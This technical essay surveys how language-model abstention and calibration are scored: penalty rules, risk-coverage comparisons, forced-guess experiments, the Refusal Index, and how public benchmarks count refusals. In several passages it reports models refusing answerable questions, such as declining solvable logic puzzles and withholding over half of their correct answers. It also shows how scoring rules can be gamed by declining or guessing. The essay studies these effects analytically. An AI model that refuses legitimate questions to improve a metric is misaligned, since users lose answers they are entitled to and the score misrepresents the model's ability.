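How many questions a model should answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a risk–coverage curve doesn't show. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test's instructions. Under these instructions, the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

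If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive, and so better than abstaining, only when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the stated threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy and a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

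The average score over a whole test depends only on coverage φ and selective accuracy a:

$$\text{score} = \varphi\,\frac{a-t}{1-t}$$

Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluators must tell the model what t is. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single model will be best at every t unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every t by adjusting how often it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for this by running the test at several values of t and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for confidence figures.

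In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They recommend creating open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks, since tests designed only to measure hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

Models don't always follow the stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured when Gemma 27B abstained in 1,000 trials. With no stated threshold, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 38.6%. When the researchers stated a threshold, it gave too little weight to its own confidence. A one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. A model can therefore score low on a test that states a threshold because it follows the instructions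 poorly, even if its confidence estimates are good.

### Why calibration matters most near the threshold

Suppose a model follows the rule and answers only when its confidence is above t. Its confidence can be far off without affecting the score, as long as it is on the correct side of t. The table shows four cases with t = 0.75.

| Confidence | True chance of being right | Calibration gap | Model's decision | Points lost by the decision |
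|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 | Answers | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Answers | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Declines | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Declines | 0 |

The largest calibration gap doesn't lower the score, because the model is right to decline at either 0.50 or 0.10, but the smallest gap does, because the threshold lies between its two probabilities.

When a gap leads to a wrong decision, the expected loss is |q − t|/(1 − t), which is at most the gap divided by 1 − t. If ECE is computed at each exact confidence level instead of in bins, the average loss over the whole test, relative to the best use of the same confidence scores, is therefore at most ECE/(1 − t). A low ECE limits this loss, but the limit is looser when errors carry a larger penalty. At t = 0.9, an ECE of 0.02 could lower the score by up to 0.2 points per question.

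The two models from the start of this section show that calibration and ranking affect the score differently. At t = 0.75, the model that always gives 70% confidence declines everything and scores 0. The model that gives 90% or 80% answers everything, gets 30% wrong and scores −0.2, despite its perfect ranking. If its developer raised the threshold for answering to 85%, it would score 0.7. No threshold would give the first model a score above 0.

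*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in a system that can give up partway through solving a problem. After each token, a small network uses the language model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops as soon as the estimate drops below a threshold. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores r, which is between 0 and 1. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule on a different scale, with r equal to t.

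One way to set this threshold is to choose how often the system should abstain, then find the threshold that gives this rate on a small set of held-out problems. Which problems the system declines then depends only on how the estimates rank them. When Davidov and colleagues squared the estimates, took their square roots or passed them through an S-shaped function, selective accuracy did not change. On new problems, the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

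The other way is to set r directly, for example from the 60% accuracy of a human expert who takes over the abandoned problems. The threshold must then match a true probability. The system stops at the first estimate below the threshold, so most of the estimates that trigger a stop are only just below it. Whether the system stops at the intended chance of success depends on how well those estimates are calibrated. The estimates were somewhat miscalibrated in all the experiments, so the researchers had to estimate the true chance of success at each threshold afterwards to compare methods fairly.

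The estimates ranked problems well. Phi-3, a small language model, solved 16% of the problems on a competition-level mathematics test. When the system abstained on 90% of the test, it got 64% of the remaining problems right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. A developer who only needs a certain abstention rate could use these estimates as they are, but one who sets r directly would need to recalibrate them first.

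### Comparing models at equal coverage

A model that learned during training when to decline has no threshold to adjust. It has one coverage and one selective risk, so it appears on the plot as a point instead of a curve.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why a single score isn't a fair way to compare models that can decline questions. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), and the second gives more right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

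Any single score over all questions has to give abstentions a value. Overall accuracy counts them as wrong answers. The share of wrong answers counts them as right ones, so a model can improve it by declining at random. Accuracy minus the share of wrong answers puts an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. This is the penalty rule's score at t = 0.5, where the 80% model scores 0.64 and the 5% model scores 0.049. At t = 0.9, the 80% model scores 0 and the 5% model scores 0.045. The two tie at a t of about 0.89.

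Zhang and colleagues instead compare models at the same coverage. If a trained model answers 72.7% of questions, they adjust the other system's confidence threshold so that it also answers 72.7%, then compare the two selective risks.

Equal coverage doesn't make the models equal in knowledge, so a lower risk could come from better answers or better abstention. For methods that start from the same original model, Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

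$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors the method corrects minus the number it introduces, divided by the number of answered questions. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 300 questions, 240 of which it had got wrong, and makes a net 35 fewer errors on the other 700. This leaves 125 errors, a selective risk of 18%. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.80 and $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.05.

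They used this to study TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, with three models on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. When the original model declined questions using a threshold on token probabilities, the figure was 59.5%, but with semantic entropy it was 84.6%. TruthRL still had lower risk, mostly because it gave better answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1%. Comparing selective risk alone could have made this advantage look like the result of better abstention.

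### When two curves cross

If one model's risk–coverage curve is lower than another's at every coverage, that model has the better AURC and AUGRC and wins any comparison at equal coverage. It can also score at least as well under any penalty if its developer sets the threshold well. When the curves cross, the better model can depend on the scoring method, as it does for Models A and B in the ten-question example. The penalty-based scores in the table use the best threshold for each model.

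| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.167 | 0.224 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | 0.12 | Tie |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 0 | 0.33 | A |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 0.25 | 0.125 | B |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Score at t = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |

B makes one confident error, then gets six answers right in a row. It is the better model for someone who wants most questions answered and can accept an occasional mistake. A is better when mistakes are so serious that the model should answer only the three questions it is most sure about. The two tie at t = 0.8.

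The penalty for a wrong answer determines which point on each model's curve scores highest. With coverage c and generalised risk G, the score equals c − G/(1 − t). Releasing more answers raises the score as long as the share of the additional answers that are wrong is below 1 − t, which is one in ten at t = 0.9.

A single penalty for wrong answers is the best basis for a decision when someone knows how harmful errors are, but every error gets the same penalty, so a wrong drug dose and a wrong film date would lose equal points. Comparing models at equal coverage requires no penalty and also works for models without a threshold, but the result may not hold at other coverages. AURC and AUGRC summarize performance over the whole range of coverage, including levels that nobody would use, and they require a confidence score for every answer. If only part of the range matters, Traub and colleagues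 suggest computing AUGRC over that part.

Curves can also cross by chance, especially at low coverage. At 5% coverage, a 1,000-question test leaves 50 answers. If 10% of them are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better at that coverage.

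## Experiments that demand an answer after a refusal

An evaluator can ask a model to guess after each question it refuses. Every question then has an answer to mark, and often a confidence as well, so the evaluator can measure what the model would have scored without refusing, instead of estimating it from the answered questions. Psychologists used a similar design on people long before anyone tried it on language models.

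### Free and forced report in memory research

Memory researchers call a test free report if people may skip questions, and forced report if they must answer them all. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, illustrate the difference with a witness who names three of the five people present at an event and makes no mistakes. The witness has named 60% of the people present, with 100% accuracy. Also naming someone who wasn't there would leave the share of people named at 60% but cut accuracy to 75%. When people must answer every question, the percentage of questions answered correctly and the percentage of answers that are correct are always the same.

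In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question and state how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test and could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

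| Format and penalty | Forced: right | Free: right among answers given | Free: right among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, 1 shekel | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| Written answers, 10 shekels | 46.7% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options, 1 shekel | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| Five options, 10 shekels | 63.5% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The figures for forced answers are averages over both penalty groups. Skipping questions made the students' answers much more accurate, but they also withheld some right answers. Their average confidence was 0.89 in the answers they went on to give and 0.29 in those they withheld. They relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. With written answers, the rank correlation of confidence with the decision to answer was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for its correlation with being right.

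The students gained more from skipping questions when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from five options, although their average calibration error was 0.13 in both formats. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers better in the written format (a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.68). With the one-shekel penalty, accuracy on the questions they answered rose by about 30 points for written answers and 21 points for the five options, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by about 9 and 16 points, respectively.

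The forced answers came first, so a decision to skip a question could not have influenced them. Only 1.1% of answers changed between the two tests. In experiments on language models, the forced answer usually comes after the refusal, which makes it harder to interpret.

### Errors caught and correct answers kept

I-CALM, proposed by Zong and colleagues, is a prompt meant to make models abstain on the right questions. It contains a request for an answer with a confidence, a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

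The evaluation has two stages. The model first answers or says "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it must give its best guess. The researchers mark the guesses along with the ordinary answers and calculate three measures:

- The error capture rate is the share of all wrong answers, forced guesses included, that the model had declined to give.
- Correct answer retention is the share of all right answers that the model gave in the first stage.
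- Their sum minus one, written J, measures how well the model aims its refusals.

J can also be written as

$$J = P(\text{declined} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{declined} \mid \text{right})$$

J is 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. A model that declines 40% of questions at random declines 40% of those it would get wrong and answers 60% of those it would get right, so its J is 0.

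These measures reveal when a model has lowered its selective risk by refusing too many questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini had a selective risk of 22% with a prompt that merely allowed "I don't know" and 36% with I-CALM. But the first prompt made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right, and its J was 0.35, compared with 0.44 for I-CALM. Given the same permission, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

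Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a threshold on stated confidence, which they applied to all answers and forced guesses and set to match I-CALM's coverage. I-CALM's J was higher by 28.7% on average, but most of that gain came from Llama, where J rose from 0.275 to 0.490. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite it rose from 0.328 to 0.380, and for GPT-5 mini it fell from 0.482 to 0.444. GPT-5 mini also did worse with I-CALM on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, where its J was 0.108 with I-CALM and 0.225 with the threshold. A model's own refusals may therefore pick out its wrong answers better or worse than a simple cut-off on its confidence does.

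### Calibration with and without the declined questions

Because every forced guess had a confidence, the researchers could compute ECE over the answered questions and over the whole test. The table shows their results for the confidence threshold on PopQA. The last column gives the lowest ECE the declined questions could have, according to the inequality for combining subsets.

| Model | Coverage | ECE, answered | ECE, all questions | ECE, declined (at least) |
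|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 0.327 | 0.389 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 0.564 | 0.533 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the declined questions makes Gemini look better calibrated, and the other two models worse calibrated, than they are on the whole test. It also shrinks the difference between models. GPT-5 mini's ECE is 0.125 lower than Gemini's on the answered questions and 0.217 lower on all of them. Each model's Brier score changes in the same direction as its ECE.

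The other published figures suggest why. About 19% of GPT-5 mini's withheld guesses were right. If all of its calibration error on these guesses was overconfidence, an ECE of 0.13 means its average confidence was about 32%, only a little too high. About 28% of Gemini's withheld guesses were right, and the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 82%. These were the answers Gemini was least confident about, and it was still far too confident in them. Llama was badly overconfident on both subsets.

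The pattern was the same when the models chose which questions to refuse under I-CALM. ECE was 0.147 on answered questions and 0.104 on all questions for GPT-5 mini, 0.308 and 0.332 for Gemini, and 0.497 and 0.446 for Llama.

### Lower risk from worse refusals

Zong and colleagues removed the parts of I-CALM one at a time and retested GPT-5 mini on PopQA to see what each part contributed.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | J |
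|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Without the request for confidence | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Without the announced points | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Without the principles | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

When the prompt did not ask for confidence, selective risk fell from 0.36 to 0.26, the lowest of the four prompts. But the model made fewer errors mainly because it answered fewer questions. Coverage fell by more than half, and J fell from 0.44 to 0.30, the lowest in the table.

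The announced points affected the model's choices, but it did not respond to them as a rational test-taker would. In another test on the same questions, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. Answering then had a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence was above about 99.4%, yet the share of errors the model caught hardly changed (48% before and 47% after). When they offered 40 points for "I don't know", more than a right answer could score, the model still gave 68% of its right answers. Raising the reward for abstaining had far more effect than raising the penalty.

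### The Refusal Index

J has a weakness too, because it depends on how many questions a model declines. A model that would get half of a test's questions wrong but declines 75% of the test must withhold some right answers, however well it chooses, so its J can't reach 1. Lower coverage alone could explain part of the fall in J from 0.44 to 0.30.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose the Refusal Index, a measure meant to stay the same when only the number of refusals changes. It is Spearman's rank correlation, across all questions, between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong if it has to answer. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a question that it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals have nothing to do with difficulty.

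Nobody can observe these probabilities in a single run, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two passes. In the first, the model takes an ordinary test and may decline questions. In the second, it gets the declined questions again with a prompt that forbids refusing. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it at first and whether its answer was wrong.

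The estimate comes from a Gaussian copula, a standard way of modelling how two quantities vary together. It assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for the tendency to be wrong, and that after rescaling they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes a cut-off and is wrong when the second passes another. The refusal rate and the error rate fix the two cut-offs. The evaluator then finds the ρ that best explains the sizes of the four groups and converts it to a rank correlation:

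$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a model answering all of 1,000 questions would get 500 wrong. It declines 500 and, when made to answer them, gets 350 wrong. This gives a ρ of 0.59, a Refusal Index of 0.57, a J of 0.40 and a selective accuracy of 70%. Now suppose a prompt that encourages answering makes the model decline only 200 questions without changing ρ. Under the copula, about 166 of the 200 would be wrong. J falls to 0.26 and selective accuracy to 58%, while the Refusal Index stays at 0.57.

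The same method can settle the question about I-CALM. GPT-5 mini's Refusal Index, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.64 with the full prompt and about 0.54 without the request for confidence. Without that request, the refusals were less well targeted at questions the model would get wrong, even after allowing for the lower coverage, though the difference is smaller than it appears from J.

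Pan and colleagues used five datasets and 16 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They tested all 16 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is hard even for leading models of that period. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Declined | Right among attempted | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
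| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

Qwen3-235B could answer far more of the questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude was better at declining the ones it would get wrong, so the two had almost the same accuracy on the questions they attempted. Across all the models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Many of the intervals overlap, so the index separates the best models from the worst but can't rank those in the middle.

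### How stable the index is

To test whether the Refusal Index stays stable when refusal rates change, Pan and colleagues ran five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. For each measure, they divided the difference between the runs with the most and the fewest refusals by the average. The mean result was 0.49 for accuracy among attempted questions and 0.07 for the Refusal Index.

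The second figure understates how much the index changed, because the index rose for some models and fell for others, and these changes partly cancel in the average. Ignoring their direction gives an average change of 0.18. The researchers also report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which avoids this cancellation. It was 0.19 for accuracy among attempted questions and 0.09 for the index, so the index varied about half as much, which is still an advantage. The advantage did not hold for every model. One had steadier accuracy than index, and the index for Gemma 3 12B changed by 0.42 on the first measure.

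The estimate also depends on the copula being roughly right. Pan and colleagues compared it with three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average. That comparison is weak evidence because, once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one number in the four groups is left to explain, and almost any copula with an adjustable correlation can match it. The runs at different refusal rates are better evidence, since a badly wrong copula would make the index drift as the model declined more questions. A check against repeated sampling is also better evidence. The researchers asked each question 100 times, used the share of refusals as a measure of uncertainty, and computed how well it separated right from wrong answers. Across models, the results had a correlation of 0.85 with the index.

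The index ranked models less consistently than other measures did. Across eight test settings, agreement between its rankings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for accuracy among attempted questions and 0.87 for the share of all questions answered correctly. Random rankings would score about 0.25. After the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index had the highest agreement, at 0.49 compared with 0.39 or less for the others. This would be expected if the index measures something separate from knowledge, but a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another. The index also needs about 25% more questions than accuracy among attempted questions to reach the same precision.

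### Refusals that come from the question format

Forced answers can also test whether a refusal reflected uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three commercial models on logic puzzles that state some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Each puzzle had a definite answer. When "Unknown" was added as a third choice, the models declined about a third of the puzzles, and the share they got right fell from 79% to 59%. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

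When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The models then had to answer "true" or "false" to the puzzles they had declined, and they got 66% right on average. If they either could solve a puzzle or guessed at random, they could solve about 32% (2 × 0.66 − 1) of the puzzles they had declined.

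But a model with a 66% chance of being right on every declined puzzle would produce the same result, and declining at 66% is sensible if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. The models were also fairly good at choosing which puzzles to decline, and about 91% of the answers they still gave were right. The averages imply a J of about 0.38, not far below the 0.44 that GPT-5 mini achieved with I-CALM on a different kind of question. The models lost many right answers when they could decline, but they lost wrong ones at a much higher rate.

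The difference between the two formats may also be partly due to the wording of the prompts. The prompt with the extra choice asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined given the facts, while the multiple-choice prompt did not mention undetermined answers. A model that chose "Unknown" may therefore have been giving a wrong answer about the puzzle instead of admitting that it couldn't solve it. This would explain why "Triangular" worked as well, since it was the only choice left for "undetermined". It also fits the reasons the models gave when the researchers asked for them. In at least 94.6% of cases, they replied that the puzzle was unanswerable, not that it was too difficult.

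The follow-up request also hinted to the models that "Unknown" was wrong. It told them to pay more attention and said the question could be reasoned out. Even so, GPT-5.4-nano did no better than chance on one set of puzzles. The models ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

Whatever the cause, adding one choice removed a third of the puzzles from the answered subset, which could greatly change a calibration score.

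### What a forced guess cannot show

When a forced guess comes from a different prompt than the refusal, the new prompt may change the answer. These three experiments ask for the guess in different ways, so there is no reason to expect the same guess from all of them. Zong and colleagues describe two stages, but their prompt asks for "I don't know" and the best guess in a single response. The instruction to guess is therefore already in the prompt when the model declines, and the guess comes straight after the refusal. Pan and colleagues start afresh with a second prompt, which includes worked examples that all give an answer. The logic-puzzle researchers continue the conversation and urge the model to try harder.

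Pan and colleagues checked whether their prompts affected accuracy. When two prompts both produced an answer to a question, the answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This is reassuring, but this comparison can't cover the questions a model answers only when forced, which matter most here.

The confidence attached to a guess is even harder to interpret. I-CALM prompts the model to leave its confidence blank when it says "I don't know" and to state one only for the guess that follows. GPT-5 mini's confidence in these guesses clustered around 0.3, and most of them were wrong. The model may have declined because its confidence was low, or it may have stated a low number because a high one would be inconsistent with the "I don't know" it had just written. Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can greatly change a model's confidence. An ECE over all questions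 therefore mixes confidence in voluntary answers with confidence in guesses made after a refusal, and it may differ from the ECE the model would have had if it could not decline.

Lucky guesses distort measures of how well a model's refusals target its errors. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 true-or-false questions and declines exactly the 400 it doesn't know. When forced to guess, it gets about 200 of those right by chance. Its refusals covered every question it got wrong, but its correct answer retention is only 600 out of 800, so J is 0.75 even though it declined only questions it didn't know. With four options per question, J would be about 0.86. Questions that need a written answer largely avoid this problem, because a blind guess is rarely right.

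Models sometimes refuse the second request too. Pan and colleagues mark these refusals as wrong, which strengthens the link between declining and being wrong and so raises the Refusal Index. They report that most models rarely refuse twice, but a model that often did would get a better score for it. The design also doesn't work for questions without a right answer, because the guesses can't be marked. Two of their datasets contained only such questions, made by removing the evidence from a passage or by adding contradictory passages, so they had to mix in ordinary questions to compute the index.

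Finally, a model's answers vary from run to run, so it may give the right name when forced even if it wasn't withholding anything it could recall the first time. Repeating both passes would show how often this happens. The forced pass could also come first and cover every question, as it did when Koriat and Goldsmith tested students. That would keep the refusal from influencing the guess and show how much the forced prompt changes answers the model was willing to give.

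## How public benchmarks count refusals

Evaluations outside research papers rarely require a model to answer questions it has refused. Most published figures on abstention come from public benchmarks that record the refusal but not the answer the model would have given. Benchmarks also differ in how a refusal affects the score.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from Google, removed duplicate and faulty questions, kept the 1,000 hardest of the rest, and used the same three grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and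 software. It adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers.

Other benchmarks have models state their confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level academic questions, and ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) contains 200 multiple-choice questions. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) has models answer questions from supplied passages, but planted flaws, such as contradictions, make many of the questions unanswerable.

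| Benchmark | What happens to a refusal | Does it ask for confidence? | Can the model decline when it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Graded "not attempted" | In a separate run | The prompt asks for a best guess |
| SimpleQA Verified | Graded "not attempted" | No | – |
| AA-Omniscience | Scores 0, while a wrong answer loses a point | No | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No separate figure | Yes | The prompt asks for an answer |
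| ConfidenceBench | Replaced by a random answer at 25% confidence | Yes | The prompt asks for an answer, but some models decline anyway |
| RefusalBench | Right if the question is unanswerable and the model gives the right reason | Yes | Yes |

Only RefusalBench gives models a way to decline while measuring their calibration. The other public benchmarks mostly measure abstention or calibration, but not both on the same responses.

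### SimpleQA's two runs

SimpleQA measures refusals and calibration separately. In the main run, a model can say that it doesn't know. To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues use a different prompt that asks for a best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%, so declining hard questions in the main run doesn't remove them from the calibration results. All the models they tested were overconfident. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer across 100 replies to the same question, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated.

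The disadvantage of using two runs is that the confidence figures come from a prompt where the model wasn't deciding whether to answer, so they don't measure how confident it was when it declined.

For the main run, Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct into an F-score, their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted,

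$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

Models that decline questions at very different rates can get nearly the same F-score. Claude 3 Haiku scored 8.2% and GPT-4o mini 8.6%, but Haiku declined 75% of the questions and got 20% wrong, while GPT-4o mini declined 1% and got 90% wrong.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess always helps if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, but the formula implies an even lower threshold. Answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator, and a right answer also adds 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35%, so any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative without this loophole.

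Whether a response counts as a wrong answer or a refusal depends partly on the grader. If a model names two possible answers and doesn't choose between them, SimpleQA's grader is instructed to mark the response incorrect, because part of it contradicts the right answer. SimpleQA Verified counts it as not attempted. Haas and colleagues changed the rule after running the original grader ten times on each response and reading the responses whose grades varied most. Many of these were hedged answers or soft refusals. A model that hedges often could therefore have higher coverage and higher selective risk on SimpleQA than on SimpleQA Verified, even with the same responses.

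### Benchmarks that ask for confidence

Humanity's Last Exam reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the benchmark launched in early 2025, the eight models in the main results had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73% and 89%.

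Those errors partly reflect how the organisers chose the questions, because they rejected any that the frontier models of the time could answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. An evaluator who keeps only those 100 will measure 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. This breaks the condition in Dawid's theorem that the selection must not depend on the outcome. Phan and colleagues say that the low accuracy is partly by design, and the same must be true of the calibration error. Models that weren't used in the filtering should be affected less, though they may share some of the same misconceptions.

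Kalai and colleagues object to treating this calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, although many users would prefer it not to answer. If all its answers were correct, its error would be 100% even though it never hallucinated.

ConfidenceBench has no option to decline either, but some models decline anyway. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, 18.7%, and a Brier score of 0.133. If that score includes the refusals, each one contributed about 0.1875, and the score on the answers alone was about 0.12, level with GPT-5 High, a much larger model. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a sample of 488 responses for this score, which excludes the 112 refusals. If the score also excludes them, counting them would raise it to about 0.143.

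Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini models almost never refused to answer on ConfidenceBench, and expressed doubt by giving a low probability instead. Claude Sonnet 4 answered all 600 ConfidenceBench prompts but attempted only 34% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified. The benchmarks differ in format, since ConfidenceBench offers four options and requires a probability, while SimpleQA Verified requires a written answer. Still, the results show that a model has no single abstention rate that holds across tests.

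### Confidence in a refusal

In RefusalBench, the model either answers or returns a code for the flaw it finds, such as missing information or a false premise. It also chooses one of five confidence levels. Muhamed and colleagues compute expected calibration error (ECE) separately for answers and refusals in the single-passage version. Across the models with reported results, ECE was between 0.406 and 0.580 on answers and between 0.226 and 0.519 on refusals.

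The confidence attached to a refusal is the model's confidence that refusing was right, not its confidence in the answer it would have given. Many of the declined questions also have no right answer. The figure for refusals therefore doesn't show that models are better calibrated on the questions they decline, and it can't replace an ECE measured by making the model guess on those questions.

Each figure also depends on which questions the model refused. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions, so its ECE on answers leaves most of them out. A refusal counts as correct only if it carries the right reason code, so a model that is right to refuse but confidently names the wrong flaw in the question will look overconfident. GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals.

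### AA-Omniscience's scores

AA-Omniscience tests what models know without search tools. The instructions tell the model to give just the answer, and to make clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because this is better than a wrong answer. They don't tell the model to state its confidence.

Another model grades each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main result, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is

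$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

This is the fixed penalty that Wei and colleagues suggested, set at one point, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions don't mention the penalty, so a model that is 60% sure has to decide whether that counts as "knowing" the answer. A low net score may therefore partly reflect a stricter reading of the instructions.

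Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it 4th of the 36 models at launch, because only three scored above zero. They say this weakness is not a problem in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%. They also suggest halving the penalty in a future version. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined everything would still score 0.

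The second measure is the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Right answers don't appear in it at all.

### The hallucination rate is not selective risk

Selective risk ignores the declined questions, while the hallucination rate counts them in its denominator. The two can point in opposite directions.

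At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest of any model. That 26% is a share of the 84% of questions it didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the test. Leaving partial answers aside, it was right on 16 of every 38 questions it attempted, or 42%, not the roughly three in four that a 26% hallucination rate might suggest.

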